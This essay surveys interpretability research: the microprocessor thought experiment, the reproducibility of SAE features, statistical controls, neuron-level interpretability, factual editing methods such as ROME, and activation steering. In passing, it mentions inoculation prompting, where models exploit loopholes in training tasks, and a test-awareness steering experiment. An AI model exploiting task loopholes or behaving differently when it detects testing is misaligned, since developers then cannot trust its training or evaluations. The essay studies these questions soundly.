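Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) gave sceptics a memorable experiment. Neuroscientists were recording from more and more neurons, and many expected that enough data would lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording tested this expectation on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that people already understood. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

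Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out all its connections, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation and treated the games as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain. Then they applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

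| Method | What they found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Sets of transistors with similar connections | What each set computes |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some removals stopped only one of the games | The general operation each transistor belongs to |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors seemed tuned to brightness | Any direct role in setting brightness |
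| Correlate pairs of transistors | Mostly weak correlations | The tight coordination of the whole chip |
| Average the activity within each region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | Any computation behind the rhythms |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Apparent flows of information | What the information was |
| Summarise all the activity with a few patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | A way to recognise them without knowing the chip |

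Removing transistors gave the most misleading results. The chip has nothing specific to any game. Its transistors form simple devices, such as adders, that any program can use, and a game will still run without a device it doesn't depend on. But a neuroscientist who found a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed might announce a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The mistake came from describing a part in terms of the three behaviours that the experimenters happened to observe, not from confusing correlation with causation, since removal is a causal test.

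None of the methods recovered the hierarchy that engineers use to explain the 6502, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run as many experiments as they liked, the same advantages that Eric Ho claims interpretability has over biology, but the structure they found meant very little.

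Interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these. They switch off attention heads one at a time, look for the inputs that most activate a neuron, and summarise activations with a few directions. The "*Donkey Kong* transistor" is a warning about any feature that researchers name after the texts they happened to test it on.

Supporters of reverse engineering reply that the experiment discredits these methods but not the goal. People do understand the 6502 completely. Enthusiasts reverse engineered it from photographs by tracing the connections and working out what the transistors did together, which is closer to how Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. Jonas and Kording proposed testing methods on known machines such as the chip before trusting them on a brain, and they didn't conclude that brains are beyond understanding. Interpretability researchers now test their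 methods in a similar way, using compiled networks and planted flaws.

The reply is persuasive about the goal in principle, but it depends on the enthusiasts' prior knowledge. They knew what a logic gate was and could expect to find gates, because human engineers had designed the chip. Some researchers believe that networks offer a similar starting point. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits programme and is now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons in modern models are understandable after all.

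## Do networks have stable parts to read, as genetics has genes?

Anyone who expects interpretability to develop like genomics or software engineering is assuming that networks have parts that different researchers would each find. Laboratories that sequence the same DNA get the same letters, and the three main catalogues of human genes agree on about seven coding genes in eight. Two people who decompile the same program should find the same variables, even if they name them differently. For several years, the leading candidates for such parts in networks were the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. These features recur much less reliably than genes do, and in late 2026 some researchers went back to studying single neurons, which much of the field had given up on.

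### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the stability of SAE features directly by training two SAEs on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

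An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched features by their detecting weights or their rebuilding weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

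They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in each of the nine SAEs appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and from the curve, it seemed likely to level off well above zero.

Some of the unmatched features made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it fitted the texts that activated the feature. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Descriptions of shared features fitted better on average, but anyone who trained only one SAE would have missed many understandable features.

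The 30% overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Longer training raised it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, as in Anthropic's 2024 loss, were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of small SAEs with the older penalty had found that more than 90% of features recurred. But the overlap fell as SAEs grew, and researchers need larger SAEs to cover more of a model. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can behave alike even when their features are not reproducible.

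### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE finds features that training created, it should find far fewer in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, much as others had tested saliency maps in 2018. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with every weight scrambled, one that kept only the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model), and one with the weights the model had before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

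They trained SAEs on all these networks and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it most. It then had to use the description to distinguish passages with the right tokens marked from those with the wrong ones. The control scored close to chance, as expected. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control, and for the largest model the results overlapped.

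Some features in the random networks explain why. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, and another responded to the word "papers". A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can pick the word out, and a feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

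spread = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the first token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has a spread of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among four tokens has a spread of ln 4, or about 1.39. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract, while in random models it stayed lower. The SAEs had therefore found something in the trained networks that the random ones lacked, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their result counts against the usual evidence for features, because descriptions can score high on average even when the network has learned nothing.

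### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false alarm once in a thousand times, 10,000 tests should produce about ten false alarms.

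*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to argue that interpretability needs better statistics. Correcting for the number of tests was enough for the salmon, but Méloux and colleagues think the trouble in interpretability goes deeper. They separate four faults:

- **Unstable estimates:** the explanation changes with the seed, the data or the settings.
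- **Poor fit:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **The wrong measurement:** researchers measure one thing and claim another, for instance when a probe finds information that the network never uses.

They consider non-identifiability the most serious because collecting more of the same data can't fix it. They demonstrate it with a tiny network that could, for example, control a light from a single switch. Neurons A and B both copy the switch, and the light is on if either neuron is 1. One researcher proposes that A controls the light, forces B to zero, and finds that the light still follows the switch. Another proposes that B controls it, forces A to zero, and gets the same result. Each explanation fits perfectly and treats the other's neuron as irrelevant. Preferring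 the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple. A third researcher who removed one neuron at a time might decide that neither matters.

Forcing a neuron to 1 while the switch is down does separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Real network | If only A matters | If only B matters | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch down | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Switch up | On | On | On | On |
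| Switch down, A forced to 1 | On | On | Off | On |
| Switch down, B forced to 1 | On | Off | On | On |

Here it's obvious which experiment to run. Large networks also contain spare routes, and when researchers remove one component, others often compensate. But these routes may work only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them.

Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network it is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. They should also run the same method on randomised copies of the network and calculate:

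p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. The words themselves reveal a good deal about both sentiment and part of speech, and random layers preserve some of that information.

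Some findings do pass the test. A probe predicting the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38%, but trained layers did clearly better than random ones, so the model had learned some geography. Passing shows only that training made a difference. Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar, and both explanations of the light would pass the test.

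### The cat, the car and the V

Neurons don't have the problem that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs, because everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons. Researchers had turned away from neurons because a single neuron's meanings seemed unrelated. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view in *Zoom In* and later retracted it in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, it responds to a single feature, and researchers should have described it by shape rather than by object. The new description is easy to test. Other V shapes should activate the neuron, and a cat photographed from an angle that hides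 the V should not.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, and later neurons seemed to recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. It was the only such circuit that he and Olah published, and he knows of no other. The toy networks of 2022 still show that superposition is possible, since they recovered the features they had packed together, but the car circuit was the standard example from a network not designed to show it.

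Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly. He kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This seems to be his best evidence, because the experiment could have shown the opposite. But "easy to interpret" is a human judgement, and such judgements have misled the field before. InceptionV1 also sorts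 photographs into about a thousand categories, so its last layer has an obvious reason to contain neurons that match things people can name. A language model has no such list of answers for its neurons to match.

Earlier results for language models had been dismal. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B gives a very different picture:

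| What the audit found | Share (approximate) |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | 90% |
| Two related jobs | 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. He argues that the apparent exceptions mostly come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new uses develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responds to the Titanic. It had also seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

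Each of these examples is convincing, but the idea is hard to refute because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. A sceptic would want to know beforehand which connections count. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on this choice, and warns against treating them as precise.

The audit's percentages also depend on its unit, the "pole". A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. The earlier toy network stored two unrelated features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. Each pole of that number represents one feature, so the audit would count two clean poles, even though this is the simplest possible case of superposition.

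### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata and four colleagues published a technical companion to the essay in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

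Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already made a case for neurons on similar grounds in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. If they are right, SAEs have lost one of their main advantages over neurons.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They gave these to a language model, which used them in three ways:

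| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | Recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text to activate the neuron | Activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The writing task is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised known examples would be a poor guide to writing a stronger one. The results are best for strong activations, which also have most of the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues admit that some neurons have several meanings, and claim only that the number of important roles is small.

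They also judge a neuron more by what it does in a circuit than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, take a similar approach and give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

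The example supports Cammarata, but it also shows that a neuron with one job can be hard to interpret. A safety auditor who saw this "adds the word John" neuron activate would not know whether the model was processing text about hacking or scripture. Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons chosen without any training usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

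### Objections to the return to neurons

Christopher Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor*, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news was limited and not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

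"Hunch" seems fair for parts of the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis. It does not seem fair for the companion study, which appeared after Potts's comment and reports measurements that others can check. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) soon checked them in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

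| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person who spent one second on each neuron would need more than three days to go through the neurons for a single token in the largest Gemma model. The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%.

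A 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor. Suppose the floor is 1.70 and a model's loss is 2.00. A 2.9% rise takes it to about 2.06, which increases the part above the floor by almost a fifth. Bushnaq (2024) made a similar complaint about SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Inserting a leading SAE at one point in a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought papers hid this by reporting losses on a scale that made the damage look minor.

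Another objection, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that success on ordinary text may not be worth much, because people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, unusual tokens that make models malfunction, and puzzles with random rules that a model has to learn from the prompt.

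### Describing a neuron, predicting it and explaining the network

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that people can describe a neuron, that the description predicts what the neuron will do, and that the descriptions together explain the whole network. In the staircase network, "A counts the raised switches" and "B signals that both are up" are short descriptions that predict both neurons perfectly. They would still be true if the weight on B in the output were −1 instead of −2, but the light would then stay on with both switches up. Someone could therefore describe every neuron correctly and still be wrong about the light. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right for the same reason.

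The evidence that people can describe most neurons is now fairly good, at least for strong activations. To settle the question, two groups could independently describe the same random sample of neurons, mixed with neurons from a randomised copy of the model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. A third group would then try to match the two sets of descriptions. If they succeeded much more often for the trained neurons, the descriptions would reflect something that training produced and that different people can find. The rules for what counts as one job would have to be fixed beforehand. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

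Even a clear success would leave the comparison with genetics incomplete. Nearly all humans have the same genes, so what a biologist learns about a gene in one person usually applies to everyone else. Similarly, networks trained from different seeds would need to develop the same neurons. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts across them. Those models were old and small, and Cammarata believes newer architectures are tidier. He could test this by training his improved InceptionV1 from several seeds and matching neurons across the resulting networks, as Paulo and Belrose did with features.

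Whether descriptions predict behaviour depends on how hard the test is. Random text is easy to reject, and 95% accuracy can be less useful than it seems. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 passages out of 10,000, and its description is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. The description would correctly identify 95 of the active passages but also wrongly pick 495 inactive ones, so about 16% of its positive predictions would be right. A harder test would let critics choose the passages after the descriptions were final. They might try other shipwrecks on the Titanic neuron, and they could test any neuron with the unusual inputs that testingthewaters lists. The descriptions should also predict what happens when researchers force the neuron on or off, better than somebody who has read only the prompt could.

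The weakest evidence is for the claim that descriptions of individual neurons combine into an accurate description of the whole network. Replacing a neuron with its description recovers 73% of the damage from removing it, but we can't infer from this what would happen if every neuron were replaced, because the errors could cancel or build up from layer to layer. Researchers could test this by replacing every neuron in a model with its description and measuring the loss. Following Bushnaq, they could express the result as the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch. If the rebuilt model performed like one trained with a hundredth of the original's computing power, the descriptions would be missing most of what the original learned from the extra training.

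Such a test would still leave the attention heads, including induction heads, unexplained, and it wouldn't show that a person could use the account. To test this, researchers could alter a few weights in a copy of the network, as in the change from −2 to −1, then give people only the account and the list of altered weights and ask them to predict which answers would change.

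## Does reading a network make it possible to edit it?

Researchers have been trying to change networks without first agreeing on what the parts are. They have rewritten facts in weights, steered activations and used probes to control what a model learns. Most of this work required much less reading than the comparisons with genetics and software suggest, and what researchers did read often didn't help them decide where to make the change.

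### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then replace it. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find the activations responsible, the researchers used causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

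1. In the clean run, they record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the clean activations back in for one token at one layer.

effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

If restoring certain activations has a large effect, the answer depends on information they carry. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the layers of ordinary neurons, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that ordinary neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches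 the end of the subject's name.

They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each layer of ordinary neurons ends in a table of weights, W. ROME treats the table as a memory that converts a key, k, into a value, v. The key is the pattern of activations for a subject, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes the table to:

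W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here k* is the key for the Space Needle, v* is a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and C records how keys overlap in ordinary text. The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other key, k. The layer's output for that key changes by s times as much as its output for the Space Needle, where:

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Ideally, s is 0 for every other subject. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, s would be 0.6, so the market would get 60% of the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris. If C is calculated from these two keys, s is exactly 0. But C can protect only as many unrelated keys as there are numbers in a key, which is a few thousand in GPT-2 XL. The model probably stores facts about more subjects than that, so some of them will shift slightly.

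By reading the network, the researchers learned only where to edit it. They didn't know how the model represents being in Paris, so they used gradient descent to find a v* that made the model give the answer they wanted.

They tested ROME on thousands of false statements and compared it with fine-tuning a single layer.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
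|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL's text described Curie as a physician in several contexts but still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a physical scientist. Fine-tuning either changed too many other facts or worked mainly for the original wording. ROME's edits worked in only one direction, however, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs another edit before it will name the Space Needle as a Paris landmark.

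### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried to overwrite each one at several layers. They measured success as a share of the greatest possible improvement, where P is the probability of the new answer:

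success = (P after the edit − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

Edits generally worked no better at layers with larger tracing effects, though they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stored them. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, there was almost no relation.

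| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% probably overstates how much the choice of layer mattered. Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation may just be the gap between the last layer and the others. Surprisingly, edits worked even at layers where tracing had found little. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

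They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same running total. In the staircase network too, changing the weight on either A or B could correct the output for two raised switches, but changing the weight on A had a side effect. Choosing the right location may therefore matter for avoiding damage, even when many locations would work.

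*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for this. The researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to change which sports the models associated with athletes. Causal tracing measures only effects on the final answer, so it can pick out components that merely extract a fact and put it into words. To find where the models looked up each athlete's sport, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer. They then fine-tuned only the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

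The researchers tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, and by retraining the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers survived better than edits to the components identified by causal tracing, and the causal-tracing edits often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Reading the network did help with editing here, but the researchers had to study the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer.

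Trial and error has also worked well for choosing where to edit. Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model at each of 160 places, five in each of its 32 layers (*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, 2025). Almost every place gave near-perfect results on the edited questions. The places differed more in how well the edits carried over to reworded questions and how much they damaged the model's general abilities, so the researchers tested for these to choose a place. The best place was in layer 22 of the Llama model but in layer 6 of a Qwen model.

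They also argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to fine-tuning. Researchers had usually trained a model on one fact until it learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts several times, as in ordinary training, raised one method's success from 75.3% to 99.7% and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. When they chose the location by trial, fine-tuning beat the leading methods based on locating facts, and it held up through 100,000 edits. Fine-tuning all the weights did more damage than confining the changes to one place, but nobody needed to know what that place did in order to choose it.

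### What a thousand edits do to a model

Companies might use editing to keep a model up to date, so the method needs to be tested over many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another. At first almost every new edit worked, but earlier edits gradually stopped working and facts about other subjects began to change. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the edited facts and the ability to do simple language tasks. Such edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes revised versions of ROME's code intended to prevent these collapses.

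Even the success rates for single edits were inflated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group that had defended fine-tuning, used six methods to correct a Llama model's wrong answers. The corrections worked 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Those tests gave the model the correct words so far and checked only the next one. A model that gets each word right 90% of the time with that help scores 90%, but it would produce a complete five-word answer only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The tests also stopped at the length of the correct answer, so they missed any nonsense that followed. After 1,000 successive edits, average success in realistic tests was only about 10%.

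Researchers have since made long sequences of edits much more stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, noticed that two leading methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed within 2,000 edits when they made them one at a time, yet a model could survive 10,000 edits made together. One-at-a-time methods calculate each change from weights that earlier edits have already altered. Liu and colleagues instead keep two running totals and always start from the original weights, W₀. In simplified form:

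A = P + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

B = (v₁ − W₀k₁)k₁ᵀ + (v₂ − W₀k₂)k₂ᵀ + …

W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

P summarises the keys that the edits should not affect. Each new fact adds one term to A and one to B, so for a single layer, making the edits one at a time gives the same result as making them all at once. The largest possible size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits with methods that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number with methods that only protect earlier keys. With the new rule, it stays below a fixed limit.

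After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the edits still worked and scores on general tests had hardly fallen. But only 49.0% worked when the question was reworded. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8%, and it had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. On a second set of facts, this score was higher, at 37.2%. A model can therefore remain fluent and do well on general tests even when thousands of edits have changed unrelated answers.

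### Golden Gate Claude and the limits of steering

Steering avoids permanent damage because it leaves the weights alone. Researchers often just add or subtract a multiple of a direction, as in the test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the direction, d, comes from an SAE, they can instead hold its feature at a fixed value, c, whatever its current activation, f. The activations, h, then become:

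h′ = h + (c − f)d

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at many times its normal maximum. The model brought the bridge into answers about unrelated subjects and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but the edit also made the model impractical for ordinary use.

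Superposition may be one reason strong steering has such broad effects. In the toy network that stored five features as the points of a pentagon, each feature at full strength produced a false reading of about 0.31 for its neighbours, and a negative constant removed it. If somebody steers one feature to ten times full strength, the false reading becomes 3.1, but the constant still removes only 0.31, leaving about 2.8. The network would then behave as if the neighbouring features were very active too.

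*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a model to bring a given concept into its answers. Simple methods worked better, including asking for the concept in the prompt. Google DeepMind had a similar result with harmful prompts, where simple probes beat SAE features.

Some of the poor performance came from choosing the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept may do little to make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored features separately on detecting a concept and on producing it, and found that most were good at only one. Keeping just the features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAEs' steering scores on AxBench. With those features, SAEs beat every other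 method that works on activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also chose features by their effect on the model's predictions, and steering improved in all three models tested.

Reading a network can help with steering it if the reading covers what a feature does as well as what activates it. Even then, choosing which features to steer is unreliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of a list of recommended features and replaced the rest with features picked at random from those ranked nearby. Some of these partly random lists worked better for steering than the original.

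Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought SAEs close to the level of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on AxBench. They call this a partial rebuttal of the benchmark's findings, but they used labelled examples to choose and name the features. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept can also train a probe or fine-tune the model, so this approach gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, the ability to find features without anyone specifying them in advance.

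### Learning arithmetic without learning to talk like a pirate

A third approach is to act while the model is still learning. Tom McGrath's proposal for "intentional design" starts by splitting an update into parts that people can read. Suppose a model trains on sums written in pirate-speak. Training calculates a gradient, g, which shows how changing the activations would affect the loss. Goodfire compares this gradient with the direction d of each SAE feature, weighted by how active the feature is:

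share of the feature = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

In McGrath's example, the features with large shares included ones for arithmetic, pirate-speak, encouraging language, and transitional phrases beginning with "So". The last two have little to do with arithmetic. McGrath imagines a language model reading such a list for every training example and using written principles to decide what the model being trained should learn from that example.

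Having decided that the model shouldn't learn pirate-speak, a developer might simply delete that part of the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

McGrath says this fails because the data still rewards pirate-speak, so training produces it another way. For example, suppose a model has only two relevant weights, a and b, which each contribute to pirate-speak, and the loss is (1 − a − b)². Starting from zero, ordinary training raises both to 0.5. If the developer deletes every update to a, training raises b to 1 instead, and the model talks like a pirate as much as it would have after ordinary training.

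Goodfire's alternative is to remove the reason for learning the unwanted behaviour. One method, preventative steering, adds the pirate direction to the activations during training. In the small model, this changes the loss to (1 − a − b − 1)², which is already zero when a and b are zero, so neither weight changes. After training, the developer stops adding the direction and the pirate-speak disappears. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam compare preventative steering to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit loopholes in its tasks. When the model exploits one, it is following its instructions, so it doesn't learn to ignore them.

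To use these methods, a developer must know in advance which behaviour to prevent. Intentional design is supposed to work this out for each example. McGrath wrote that suitable algorithms exist for fairly simple behaviours, but said on the podcast that Goodfire was withholding some details for commercial and safety reasons. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how well selecting parts of an update works.

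### A probe as the source of reward

In Goodfire's most detailed published example, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Their method doesn't split gradients.

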